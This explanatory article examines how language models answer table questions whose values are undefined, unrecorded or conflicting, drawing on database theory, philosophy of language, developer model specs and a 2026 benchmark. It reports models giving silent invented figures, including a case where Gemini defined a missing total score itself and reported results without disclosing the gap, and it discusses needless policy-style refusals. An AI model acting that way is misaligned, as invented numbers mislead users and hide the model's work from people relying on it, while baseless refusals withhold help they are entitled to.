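# When a Table Does Not Define the Number Asked For: Invented Values, Refusals and Reports of "Undefined" in Language Models

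## What does it mean for a table not to define a quantity?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People also use them to analyze tables. They attach a spreadsheet or connect a company database, then ask for a total, an average or a growth rate. Usually the number exists, and the only risk is that the model finds or computes it incorrectly. But sometimes the table does not define the number requested. A growth rate from a base of zero has no value, nor does the average of an empty group, and a profit margin can't be calculated from a table that doesn't include costs. Models often answer such requests with an unsupported number, meaning a specific figure that the table does not determine, and the user sees nothing to distinguish it from any other answer.

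Researchers usually call these questions unanswerable, a term that covers any question the given material does not settle. The reasons vary widely. A figure that somebody forgot to enter may be found later, but division by zero has no result to find. A reply that suits one case can be wrong for the other, so experiments on these questions are hard to interpret unless the cases are separated first.

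### Tables, schemas and queries

A table holds one record per row and one attribute per column. A database's schema is the list of its tables, columns and data types (number, text, date), and it determines what users can record before anyone enters data. A query is an instruction for computing a result from the tables. In a spreadsheet, it is a formula. In most databases, it is a statement in SQL, and Python programmers often use pandas, a library for handling tables. SQL uses the marker NULL where no value is present.

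The small table below, with revenue in thousands of dollars, is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

| Region | Q1 revenue | Q2 revenue | Q2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 150 | 300 |
| South | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| East | 80 | NULL | 160 |

Growth from the first quarter to the second is (Q2 − Q1) / Q1. For North that is (150 − 120) / 120, or 25%. For South it is (45 − 0) / 0. No number multiplied by 0 gives 45, so South's growth rate is undefined, even though its revenue rose from 0 to 45.

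East does have a growth rate, but the table does not contain enough to work it out, because nobody has entered the amount the region took in during the second quarter.

The mean Q2 revenue of regions with more than 500 orders is also undefined in ordinary arithmetic. The busiest region, North, had 300 orders, so the sum and the count are both 0 and the mean would be 0/0. Every number multiplied by 0 gives 0, so every number fits as the quotient and there is no single answer. South's growth, by contrast, is undefined because no number fits.

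North's profit margin, finally, is revenue minus cost, divided by revenue. No column holds costs.

### A query as a partial function

A partial function assigns at most one output to each input, so some inputs may have no output. Inst(S) denotes the set of all complete tables that fit a schema S. A numerical query q is a partial function from Inst(S) to the real numbers, and its domain is the set of tables for which it has a value. A table defines the quantity q if the table is in that domain.

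If South's Q1 revenue were 30, its growth rate would be (45 − 30) / 30, or 50%. With 0 in that cell, the formula divides by zero and has no result. The wording of the request and the schema are the same in both cases, so whether the growth rate is defined depends on the question and the table together, under given rules of arithmetic. Experimenters use this to build matched pairs, which are two test items that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unanswerable. In this example, changing a single cell would be enough to create such a pair.

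The definition assumes a table without gaps, and East's row has one. Database theory supplies the repair. Imieliński and Lipski (1984), in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, read a null as a value that is unknown at present, for an attribute that does apply. A table with nulls then stands for a whole set of possible tables, roughly one for each way of filling the gaps, and running a query on it means running the query on every member of the set. Imieliński and Lipski worked with queries that return tables. Carried over to queries that return a number, the idea sorts requests quite finely:

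- Every way of filling the gap gives the same number. North's growth is 25% whatever East earned, so the gap is harmless.
- Every way gives a number, but the numbers differ. East's growth is −100% if it earned nothing in Q2, 0% if it earned 80 and 50% if it earned 120. This is an unknown value.
- No way gives a number. South's growth stays undefined whatever anyone writes in East's row.
- Some ways give a number and some do not. Ask for East's Q1 revenue as a multiple of its Q2 revenue, and the answer is 2 if Q2 was 40, and undefined if Q2 was 0. Here even the existence of the value is unknown.

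An unknown value can also be estimated. North and South each earned 0.5 (500 dollars) per order in Q2. At that rate, East's 160 orders would have brought in 80, and its growth would be zero. An analyst could reasonably offer this figure, labelled as an estimate, and someone with the invoices could check it. South's growth rate can't be estimated, because it has no true value.

### Five conditions, and where they blur

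Five conditions can keep a table from defining the requested number. Illustrating two of them requires small additions to the example: a loosely worded question and a second sheet that lists North's Q2 revenue as 165.

| Condition | Request | Why the table does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No value under the rules | South's growth; mean Q2 revenue of regions with over 500 orders | Division by zero |
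| Concept absent from the schema | North's profit margin | No column for costs |
| Value not recorded | East's growth | Q2 revenue is NULL |
| Records in conflict | North's growth, given the second sheet | 25% on one sheet, 37.5% on the other |
| Wording with several readings | "Did North or South grow more?" | South in dollars (45 against 30); no comparison in percent |

Only the requests in the top row are undefined in the strict sense, meaning that the value does not exist under the stated rules and the given table, whatever the person or model answering knows. East's growth is unknown rather than undefined. Conflicting records give two values, each with some support, and a rule of precedence, such as preferring the audited sheet, would decide between them. A loosely worded request needs clarification, after which it may turn out to be ordinary or undefined. The last question is undefined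 if it is read as asking about percentages, because that reading requires South's growth rate.

The profit margin is harder to classify. No query on this table can compute it, because nothing in the schema expresses cost. Imieliński and Lipski make a related point when they call a query a partial mapping, one that applies only to tables of the type it expects. But North surely has a margin, recorded in somebody's accounts, so the margin can also be seen as an unknown value, like East's missing cell, except that a whole column is missing. Even with a cost column, South's margin for the first quarter would be undefined, because calculating it means dividing by revenue, which was 0.

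South's growth rate is undefined if the region was open in Q1 and sold nothing. But if someone entered the 0 because the sales figure had not arrived, the growth rate exists and is unknown. The table doesn't show which is the case, so a careful reader would want to know how the company records missing figures before calling the growth rate undefined.

Research on language models uses a coarser division. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) distinguishes three classes. *Structural impossibility* means that a prompt violates a formal rule, so no admissible answer exists. Examples include division by zero, the square root of a negative number over the reals, the inverse of a singular matrix and a Python expression that raises a type error. Anyone can verify such a case from the rules alone. *Epistemic unanswerability* means that a correct answer could exist but the evidence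 supplied does not determine it. Du and Hu test this with questions about a paragraph that does not contain the answer. A *false-premise* question assumes something untrue, and Du and Hu want the reply to reject that assumption. An example from the sales table would be "Why did North's revenue fall in Q2?"

South's growth falls under structural impossibility. East's growth and North's margin are epistemic cases, and conflicting records loosely fit there too, because evidence that supports two answers doesn't determine one. The scheme has no category for ambiguous wording. The empty mean fits two categories. It is a division by zero, which puts it under structural impossibility, but "the regions with over 500 orders" also presupposes that there are some, so a grader could equally put it under false premises.

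Du and Hu warn against merging the classes because, they argue, the classes differ in what counts as the true answer, how to build matched pairs, and how models behave when experimenters intervene on their internals. Their main evidence comes from mathematics and code and includes no tables. A finding about paragraphs with a missing fact therefore needs a new test before anyone applies it to a growth rate from zero, as does a finding about bare arithmetic before anyone applies it to a spreadsheet.

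### Codd on what is missing and what does not apply

Database designers met the same difficulty decades before language models existed. E. F. Codd, who invented the relational model on which SQL databases rest, wrote about applicable and inapplicable missing information in the December 1986 issue of SIGMOD Record, and more fully in *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990). The book separates two reasons for an empty cell. If a supplier is known to sell a part but its current price has not reached the database, the price is *missing but applicable*, meaning that it is unknown for now. If an employee is unmarried, the spouse's name is *missing and inapplicable*, which is closer to unknowable, given the state of the part of the world that the database describes.

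Codd proposed two marks for missing values, an A-mark for a value that is applicable but unknown and an I-mark for one that is inapplicable. Under his rules for calculating with them, if x is an ordinary value, then x + A = A, x + I = I and A + I = I, and the same pattern holds for subtraction, multiplication and division. Anyone with permission to update a column may replace an A-mark once the value is known, but replacing an I-mark takes special authorization, because a sales commission entered for someone who sells nothing is probably an error.

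Other columns can sometimes show which mark is right. In Codd's example, an employee's job category shows whether a commission applies. East's row lists 160 orders for the second quarter, so the region was trading and its blank revenue cell should get an A-mark (applicable but missing). If a region had closed in March, a blank in its row should get an I-mark (inapplicable) instead.

The I-mark does not apply to South's growth rate, even though a growth rate is a property that regions generally have and South lacks. The marks describe what is missing from storage, and nothing is missing from South's row. On the average of an empty set, Codd held that 0/0 is undefined in elementary mathematics and that the difficulty has nothing to do with missing information. Codd also discussed, but left for later, what the book calls the "half-missing" case, where the exact value is unknown but a narrow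 range or a few likely values are known. The estimate of 80 for East would fall under that heading.

SQL uses a single NULL instead of the two marks. The two-mark proposal would have required a logic with four truth values, and it never gained wide acceptance. NULL can therefore mean that nobody recorded a value, that the attribute does not apply, or that a computation had no rows to work on, and someone who sees only NULL in a result cannot tell which.

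Some database theorists would do without nulls. Date's *A Relational Approach to Missing Information* describes a method that splits tables until no cell needs one. Region and orders would go in one table and Q2 revenue in another, with rows only for North and South because East's figure is missing. This removes the null from storage, but the mean over regions with more than 500 orders still has no values to average, because no region matches under either design.

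### The same request under different conventions

Whether a value exists depends on the rules of the software being used, and these rules vary. Gatterbauer and Sabale (2025), in *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language*, distinguish the core of a query, which is how it combines its inputs, from *conventions*, which are system settings that change the result without changing the core. In their example, table R has the single row (1, 2) and table S is empty. For each row of R, the query sums certain values in S. SQL returns the row (1, NULL), while Soufflé, a logic-based query language that has no NULL, returns (1, 0).

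Defining the sum of an empty group as 0 makes good mathematical sense. The sum over two groups of rows that do not overlap should equal their separate sums added together, and when one group is empty, this holds only if its sum is 0. In SQL, the sum of an empty group is NULL, so adding it to a total of 195 gives NULL and loses the 195. The drawback of 0 is that it looks the same in print whether no region qualified or the qualifying regions sold nothing.

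The SQL standard nonetheless specifies what aggregate functions return over an empty set: COUNT gives the number of rows, while AVG, MAX, MIN and SUM give null. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, quoted this rule in 2008 in reply to a user who had reported the null as a bug. PostgreSQL's manual notes that users might expect a sum over no rows to be zero. In an earlier message, Lane had found null sensible for a maximum over no rows but less so for a sum: "I'd have defined it as returning zero, myself." Codd also objected to SQL always returning null. His book gives the example of a company that totals salaries by department when some departments have no staff, and proposes letting the user choose whether to leave those departments out or give them a stated value.

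In pandas 0.21, the sum of an empty column was NaN, short for "not a number". Within months, the developers changed it to 0 in the next version in response to user feedback, according to the release notes, *Version 0.22.0* (2017). An optional setting, `min_count=1`, brings NaN back. The mailing-list discussion, *Feedback request for return value of empty or all-NA sum*, set out three options. Returning 0 would match NumPy, R and MATLAB, and returning a missing value would match SQL. A mixed rule would have returned 0 for an empty column and a missing value for a column whose entries are all missing, which would have distinguished having no values from having unknown ones.

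According to pandas' guide *Working with missing data*, the sum of data that is empty or entirely missing is 0 by default. So even without a language model, a pandas user who totals East's Q2 revenue gets 0, with no warning that the figure is missing.

Tools differ just as much in how they handle division by zero. PostgreSQL stops with an error, MySQL returns NULL, and Microsoft Excel displays #DIV/0!. Some proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, define the quotient as 0 so that division has a value for every input. The table compares three common tools on the example, with an empty cell in place of NULL in Excel.

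| Computation | PostgreSQL | pandas | Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| South's growth, (45 − 0) / 0 | Error | Infinity | #DIV/0! |
| Mean over no rows | NULL | NaN | #DIV/0! |
| Sum over no rows | NULL | 0 | 0 |
| East's growth, (blank − 80) / 80 | NULL | NaN | −100% |
| Mean of the Q2 revenue column | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Excel gives −100% for East because its arithmetic formulas read an empty cell as 0. The table does not support this figure, which is alarming because it implies that the region's sales fell to zero. The NaN in the pandas column is ambiguous, much as NULL is, because pandas uses it both for missing data and for results such as 0/0. The pandas developers explain that they chose it largely for simplicity and performance. Databases can also fail to distinguish missing values from undefined results. If a fourth region had 0 in Q1 and NULL in Q2, its growth would be undefined whatever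 value replaced the NULL, but PostgreSQL, MySQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server all return NULL for NULL divided by 0, the same result as for East.

In SICStus Prolog, a version of the logic programming language Prolog, an aggregate over no solutions fails and yields no result. The manual page on the aggregation operator calls this the only sensible definition for a maximum, a minimum or a mean. Of all these designs, this one follows the idea of a partial function most literally.

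The last row of the table depends on how the NULL is treated. SQL's AVG drops NULLs before it counts, so the mean of Q2 revenue is (150 + 45) / 2, or 97.5. Someone who reads the NULL as zero gets 195 / 3, or 65. One database product of Codd's time used zero to mark missing numbers in every numeric column. His book rejects this because businesses need zero for real quantities, such as the stock of a part or the debt of a customer. The 97.5 is correct only as the mean for regions with a recorded figure. The mean over all three regions is (195 + x) / 3, where x is East's revenue, and that equals 97.5 only if East earned 97.5. At the estimate of 80 it would be about 91.7. Skipping the NULL distorts a ratio more. Total Q2 revenue divided by total Q2 orders is 195 / 550, or about 0.35 per order, because East's orders are included and its revenue is not. Both regions with complete records earned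 0.5 per order.

Whether a sum over no rows is undefined depends almost entirely on software convention. Both 0 and NULL have serious defenders, so a test question that does not state its convention invites a dispute over grading. The choice of software matters much less for South's growth rate. PostgreSQL, pandas and Excel print different things, but none of them prints an ordinary percentage, so a reply of "45%" would be wrong under all three.

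## How does reporting "undefined" differ from abstaining or refusing?

Suppose a user asks for the South region's growth from the first quarter to the second. A model can reply in several ways, which leave the user with different beliefs about the region.

| Reply | Example | What the user is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "South grew 45%." | The rate exists and is 45% |
| Number with a caveat | "Roughly 45%, though the base was small." | The rate exists and is somewhere near 45% |
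| Silent substitution | "South grew 200%." | The ordinary growth rate is 200% |
| "I don't know" | "I'm not sure what South's growth was." | The rate exists, and somebody else may know it |
| Policy-style refusal | "I can't help with financial analysis." | The rate exists, but a rule prevents the model from giving it |
| Clarifying question | "Does the 0 mean no sales, or a figure that hadn't arrived?" | The answer depends on how the company keeps its records |
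| Report of undefinedness | "South has no growth rate for this period, because its Q1 revenue was 0." | There is no rate to look for |
| Report with a related figure | The same, plus "Revenue rose by 45, from 0 to 45." | There is no rate, and sales went from nothing to $45,000 |

The caveat in the second row does little good because it suggests that the true rate is close to 45%, when no true rate exists.

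Silent substitution is harder to spot because the arithmetic can be correct. The 200% comes from the midpoint formula, which divides the change by the average of the two quarters (45 / 22.5 = 2). Analysts use this formula partly because it works when the base is zero. But it gives 200% for any rise from zero, however large, and a user who doesn't know about the switch will compare South's 200% with North's 25%, which comes from the usual formula. If the model names the formula, the 200% is a legitimate related figure, though not a very informative one.

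Answering "I don't know" and giving a policy-style refusal both avoid a wrong number, but they imply that a right one exists. After a refusal, the user may reword the request to get around the supposed rule or take it to another assistant. The refusal also gives the wrong reason, since the request is harmless. Evidence from models' internals also suggests that recognizing an impossible request and refusing a harmful one are separate processes.

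### A claim about the request

Whether to abstain depends on the responder. If two assistants are asked about North's growth and only one can open the file, that one should answer 25% and the other should say that it doesn't know. The second assistant would no longer have a reason to abstain once it could read the file. South's growth rate is undefined for every responder, and a larger model, better software, more time or complete knowledge of the region would not produce a percentage.

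Saying that a number is undefined makes a claim about the request, which can be true or false. If a model called North's growth undefined, that would be a false rejection, and anyone could show the error by dividing 30 by 120. If the model instead said "I don't know North's growth", the answer might be overcautious or even insincere, but nothing in the table could refute it.

A responder has good reason to abstain when no answer seems likely enough to be right, and less reason as its confidence rises. Reporting "undefined", by contrast, requires confidence, which the 0 in South's row can amply justify, so "I think it may be undefined" would be too tentative. Teaching a model to abstain when unsure may therefore not help with South at all, because the model can be quite sure that the answer is 45%.

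Sometimes the responder can't tell whether a value exists. If South's 0 might stand for a late report, an honest responder abstains on whether there is a growth rate, but states firmly what follows if the 0 is a true zero and what follows if it isn't.

"The table does not record East's Q2 revenue" is also a claim about the material that can be true or false, and it can deserve full confidence. A grader who only checks for a number would count it together with "I don't know". A reply without a number may mean that no value exists, that a value exists but the table does not determine it, or that the responder can't tell, so the wording has to make clear which is meant.

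### Does the difference matter in practice?

The difference between reporting "undefined" and abstaining or refusing doesn't matter when nobody will act on the reason the percentage is missing. An accountant who only needs to keep an invented figure out of a filing is equally safe with either reply. A chart that leaves a gap for South looks the same in both cases, as does a form that accepts only a number or a blank.

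The difference between these replies matters when someone has to decide what to do next. For East, it makes sense to look for the missing figure, perhaps by calling the regional office. Calling about South's growth rate wouldn't help because it is undefined, so the user should change the question instead. The difference also matters in automated systems. Suppose a program treats "I don't know" as a temporary failure and passes the question to other models until one returns a figure. For South, the program can get a percentage only if a model invents one.

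The reason a growth figure is missing also affects later calculations. A manager who wants the average growth of the three regions could reasonably use an estimate for East, such as the 0% implied by its order count. South's growth is undefined, so there is nothing to estimate. The manager could leave South out and say so, or use a defined quantity instead, such as the 62.5% combined growth of North and South, which together went from 120 to 195.

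A user can also check a stated reason. If the reason is that Q1 revenue was 0, the user can look at that one cell and confirm the figure, or correct it if it is wrong.

### The King of France

Philosophers have long argued about descriptions that fit nothing. In *On Denoting* (1905), Bertrand Russell considered the sentence "The present King of France is bald". He analysed it as asserting that there is exactly one present King of France and that this person is bald. France had no king, so on this analysis the sentence is false.

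"South's growth rate is 45%" has the same form. It asserts that South has exactly one growth rate and that this rate is 45%. South has none, so the sentence is false. The mean over regions with more than 500 orders fails Russell's uniqueness requirement instead, because every number would fit.

Russell also showed why denying such a sentence is risky. "South's growth rate is not 45%" is true if it means that the whole claim is mistaken, but false if it means that South has a growth rate other than 45%. A user who asks "Was it 45%?" and gets a plain "no" will probably assume the second meaning and ask for the right figure.

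P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that if somebody today seriously said that the King of France was bald, listeners would not call the statement false. They would say that there is no King of France, and the question of truth or falsity would not arise. The statement takes the king's existence for granted, and philosophers now call such an assumption a presupposition.

The dispute makes little practical difference to a grader. The answer "45%" is false on Russell's view and neither true nor false on Strawson's, so it is unacceptable on both. On both views, the problem is also not the speaker's ignorance, since someone who knows that France is a republic is not missing a fact about whether its king is bald. A sentence such as "No number is South's growth rate" is safe under either theory because it describes the failure without assuming that the rate exists.

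### Databases that correct the question

In 1978 Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applied this idea in a database system. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* starts from the convention that, in cooperative conversation, a person who asks a question should believe that more than one direct answer is possible. A listener can therefore infer some of the questioner's beliefs from the question.

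Kaplan distinguished two ways a question can rest on a false belief. A question *presupposes* a proposition if every direct answer entails it. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, because answering with any day entails that he does. A question *presumes* a proposition if all but one of its direct answers entail it. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them, because only "yes" entails this. If Sandy never took them, "no" is correct but leaves the questioner thinking that Sandy failed.

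The distinction applies to the sales table. Asking for the mean Q2 revenue of regions with more than 500 orders presupposes that such regions exist, because any mean entails at least one. Asking for their total revenue only presumes it, because a total of 60 would entail that some region qualified but a total of 0 would not. If the software defines an empty sum as 0, "zero" correctly answers the question about the total but still misleads the user. Asking for South's growth rate, like asking for the mean, carries a presupposition, because every percentage entails that a rate exists.

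Kaplan called a run of correct but useless replies "stonewalling". In one invented example, a user asks a database which students got an F in a certain course and receives an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers no. Asked how many passed, it answers zero. The user learns that the course wasn't given that term only by asking a fourth question, whether it was.

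Kaplan's system, CO-OP, aimed to correct the mistake at the first question. It converted each question into a graph whose nodes were sets and whose links were relations between them. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" yields four sets: students, Fs, linguistics and courses. CO-OP ran the whole query first. If the result was empty, it ran each connected part of the graph as a separate query and looked for the smallest part that also returned nothing. If the database contained no linguistics courses, it would answer "I don't know of any linguistics courses" instead of "None". The checks ran only after an empty result, so successful queries took no longer, and the method needed no facts about universities beyond a vocabulary and the database.

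A pilot version of CO-OP ran on a live database of research projects at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In the sample session, a department chair looks for research money. When the chair asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage, CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage. When the chair asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods, CO-OP finds no mistaken assumption to correct, so it replies that it knows of nothing and offers a list of everything NASA Headquarters sponsors. This early reply resembles the reply that South has no growth rate but its revenue rose by 45.

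CO-OP's reply, "I don't know of any linguistics courses", is more cautious than a report of undefinedness because it covers only the courses in the system's database. Saying that no such courses exist would be justified only if the database lists every course. Similarly, a model can say that no region had more than 500 orders if the sales table covers the whole company, but if the table is an extract, the model should say that no region in the table did.

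The method would also have missed the problem with South's growth rate, because the region exists, both quarters have revenue figures, and no part of the question picks out an empty set. The false assumption is that the divisor is not zero. A system would need a separate test for that, which is easy to write, but the kind of presupposition failure CO-OP handles does not include a zero divisor.

### Which reply fits which condition?

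Each of the five conditions that can keep a table from defining a number calls for its own reply.

| Condition | Request | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| No value under the rules | Mean Q2 revenue of regions with over 500 orders | "There is no mean, because no region had more than 500 orders. North had the most, with 300." |
| Concept absent from the schema | North's profit margin | "The table has no costs. If you can add North's, I can work out the margin." |
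| Value not recorded | East's growth | "East's Q2 revenue is missing. At the other regions' 0.5 per order it would be 80, which means no growth." |
| Records in conflict | North's growth, with two sheets | "25% on the first sheet and 37.5% on the second. Do you know which one is final?" |
| Wording with several readings | "Did North or South grow more?" | "South in dollars, by 45 against 30. In percent there is no comparison, because South started from 0." |

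The last reply doesn't include a clarifying question, although ambiguity is the most obvious reason to ask one. With only two readings, covering both is quicker. Asking makes more sense when there are many readings, when each would take a lot of work, or when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

Models seldom do either without prompting, according to Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues (2026), in *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering*. They describe six sources of ambiguity:

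- The question fits several rows, as when a table contains two people called John.
- It fits several columns, such as "points" in a table with two kinds of points.
- A ranking has ties, so there is no single top three.
- The form of the answer is unclear, for instance a name or an ID number.
- The table leaves out a unit, such as the currency of a salary.
- The question relies on an operation that nobody has defined, such as finding the "most recent" ID when the IDs carry no dates.

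The question "Did North or South grow more?" is closest to the last kind. Ties are hard to separate from undefined values. "The three people with the most points" requires exactly one such trio, and a tie for third place breaks that requirement, just as 0/0 does for the mean.

Osés Grijalba and colleagues wrote 300 ambiguous questions about 20 datasets and put them to nine models without mentioning ambiguity. A reply passed if it said that several answers were valid, listed them, or explained the competing readings. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed on 52 of the 300 (about 17%) when it had the table in its prompt, and on 15 when it worked through Python code without seeing the full table. It answered about 80% of 474 unambiguous questions correctly in both settings, so poor reading of tables can't explain most of its failures on the ambiguous ones. All nine models are well behind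 the best available in late 2026. The test also differs from one of undefined requests, because its questions have several valid answers rather than none.

The researchers then asked the same models directly whether each question was ambiguous. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with the table in its prompt, now caught 72% of the ambiguous questions, but 36% of the questions it flagged were clear. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, caught 93%, but only 39% of its flags were right, about what it would have scored by flagging everything. One clear question it flagged asked for the three hottest temperatures on record. A model that has learned to look for problems will also flag some questions that have none. With undefined requests, the same error would be rejecting a request for a number that the table does define.

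The six kinds do not include missing values. The paper says a model should ideally ask the user how to handle them, and leaves questions about nonexistent data and impractical operations to future work.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's language models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) covers invented facts, uncertainty and clarification in some detail, mostly through examples of good and bad replies.

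The document's rule on invented facts depends on what the user expects. If someone asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, the model may supply them, because nobody will take them as true. A user asking about a spreadsheet would take an invented number as true. The document also treats it as a violation to state that exactly 127 large animal species died out in the last ice age when the evidence supports only "over 100" or a range.

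On uncertainty, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This puts "I don't know" above both "roughly 45%" and "45%" for South. The rank of "undefined" depends on what counts as an answer. If an answer must be a percentage, no answer can be right, and "undefined" ties with "I don't know". If "undefined" counts as an answer, it can rank first. The second reading is better because the first would not rank "undefined" above "I don't know", even though it is more informative.

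The same document lists five causes of uncertainty: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear instructions, the unpredictability of the future, and "inherent world limitations", where the nature of the world rules out a definitive answer. The last is closest to the case where no value exists. But its examples are subjective experiences, historical counterfactuals and private information, which someone else does know. The category therefore includes both values that don't exist and values the model doesn't know, and the document treats both as reasons to express uncertainty. For numbers, it advises using round figures, words such as "about", or a range. That advice suits East, whose revenue can be estimated, but following it for South would be a mistake.

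Elsewhere the 2025 document supports something closer to Kaplan's corrective replies, in which the model tells the user what is wrong with the request rather than only withholding an answer. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, "I can't answer that" is a violation, and the recommended reply says that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. When a user assumes that the Earth is flat, the model should point out the scientific consensus.

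Clarifying questions have a drawback in this framework, so the model should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. For example, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for the city in New York and note that the user may have meant another Rochester. For South, the model would assume the 0 is real, say so, and report that no growth rate exists.

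On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and an undefined growth rate is often such a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which again concerns the model's own state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the new text, Mowshowitz reports, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings where it can and seek clarification as needed.

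*Claude's Constitution*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, and it plays a part in training. The January 2026 version asks Claude to be truthful, sincerely asserting only what it believes, and calibrated, expressing no more or less confidence than it has. If Claude has noticed the zero in South's row, both norms rule out "45%" and allow a fully confident "undefined". But because they concern whether Claude's assertions match its beliefs, they don't by themselves distinguish a value that doesn't exist from one that Claude doesn't know.

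Neither company says that its models always behave as described. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI about the new Spec. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that overall compliance with the Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates average over everything the Spec covers, from harmful requests to the quality of the work, so a model could score well on them and still report 45% growth for South.

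## How often do models return a number that the table does not support?

In a large test from August 2026, eight language models analysed data files in which something essential was missing or contradictory. About 85% of their replies contained no valid refusal. The researchers classified these failures on one part of the test, where three quarters were definite answers with no hint of a problem. Some older models did far better on an older test, which used small tables and warned the models beforehand.

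The requests in both tests involve values that nobody recorded, quantities that no column holds, or records that disagree, and the tests' figures apply only to those conditions. Neither test includes a request like South's growth rate, for which no value exists.

### Breaking the path to an answer

The August test comes from Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*. They treat an analysis as a path of K steps from the question to the answer. For each step k, Fₖ is 1 if the files hold accurate, sufficient and consistent evidence for that step, and 0 if they don't. Rₖ is 1 if the model can carry out the step correctly. The model can reach a correct answer only if

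F₁R₁ × F₂R₂ × … × F_K R_K = 1,

which requires every F and every R to be 1. To compute North's profit margin, for example, a model must at some point find North's costs. The sales table has none, so F is 0 at that step and the whole product is 0, however well the model handles the rest.

Shi and colleagues started from questions with known answers in two existing collections. AIDABench-QA consists mostly of Excel workbooks, and DABench almost entirely of CSV files, which are tables stored as plain text. They then broke the path in seven ways:

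| Change | Tasks | Replies with no valid refusal (AIDABench-QA) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a necessary file | 32 | 65% |
| Remove a necessary column, or ask about one that isn't there | 396 | 72% |
| Blank out necessary values | 282 | 78% |
| Remove evidence that only a later step needs | 121 | 79% |
| Remove labels that show what the values refer to | 18 | 95% |
| Give two different columns the same header | 208 | 98% |
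| Add a conflicting value for the same fact | 148 | 99% |

The task counts cover both collections. The last column is calculated from the counts and percentages that Shi and colleagues give for AIDABench-QA, pooled over the eight models.

Language models built most of the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose suitable changes for each question, Kimi K3 edited the files, and a program checked the edits against the rules. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the question could still be answered reliably. Finally, ten experts reviewed the candidates, and Shi and colleagues kept an item only if at least 90% of the votes on it were "valid". About 86% of the candidates passed. The finished benchmark has 1,205 unanswerable tasks and another 1,135 items in which the form of the data changes but the answer stays the same. This second group measures how often a model fails on the changed version after answering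 the original correctly, but the scores don't separate false rejections from wrong numbers.

Each model worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could open the files and run Python and Bash commands. Another language model graded the final reply 1, 0.5 or 0. A reply counts as a full refusal and scores 1 if it declines or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and offers no concrete result. A partial refusal, which recognizes the problem but still gives a speculative or substitute answer, scores 0.5. Everything else scores 0, including a refusal for the wrong reason and a reply with no usable answer.

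### The scores

GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 24.21% over the two collections, followed by Qwen3.7-Max (14.92%), Claude Sonnet 5 (13.58%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (6.98%) and Qwen3.6 27B (6.04%). GPT-5.5 may have had a slight advantage because the benchmark included only items that the closely related GPT-5.4 had labeled unanswerable.

Even the best average slightly overstates the model's performance, because it includes half marks for partial refusals. GPT-5.5 refused fully on 13% of the AIDABench-QA tasks and 20% of the DABench tasks. Half marks can also understate performance, since a model that estimated East's missing revenue and labelled the figure as an estimate would earn only 0.5 for a useful answer. But counting every partial refusal as a full one would raise GPT-5.5 only to 33% and 30%, so the scoring rule can't account for most of the failures.

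Contradictions were much harder to catch than gaps. Across all models, the average score was 16.49% when Shi and colleagues removed information and 0.46% when they made it conflict. A missing column can interrupt a calculation because the program can't find it. Two conflicting entries let the calculation continue, so a model notices the conflict only if it checks something the arithmetic doesn't require. The missing labels fit this explanation. They count as removed information, but every value needed for the calculation was still in place, and models overlooked them almost as often as contradictions. That comparison rests on only 16 AIDABench-QA tasks, though.

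For AIDABench-QA, Shi and colleagues also classified the 3,695 replies without a valid refusal by type of failure. They labelled 74.8% of them silent unsupported answers, which is about 61% of all replies to the unanswerable tasks in that collection. The 61% figure is probably the closest available estimate of how often a user would receive an invented result without warning, though it isn't exactly a rate of unsupported numbers because some questions ask for names or lists. The remaining failures include replies where the model identified the gap but answered anyway, analyses that ran out of steps, and empty replies.

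### A total score built from four other scores

One of the ten failures that Shi and colleagues describe in detail shows how a model produces such a number. The original workbook contains performance evaluations of outsourced staff, with four "dimension" scores and a total score for each person. The researchers deleted the column of total scores, then gave Google's Gemini the workbook and asked for the mean total score and the proportions of high and low performers.

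Gemini found that no sheet contained the total score column. Because the range for high performance and the scale of the dimension scores both ended at 5, it defined the total as the mean of the four dimension scores. The file contains no such rule, and the total could be a weighted sum or include something that the four dimensions leave out. Gemini's answer reported a mean of 3.16, with 16.16% high performers and 38.77% low performers, but didn't mention that the total scores were missing.

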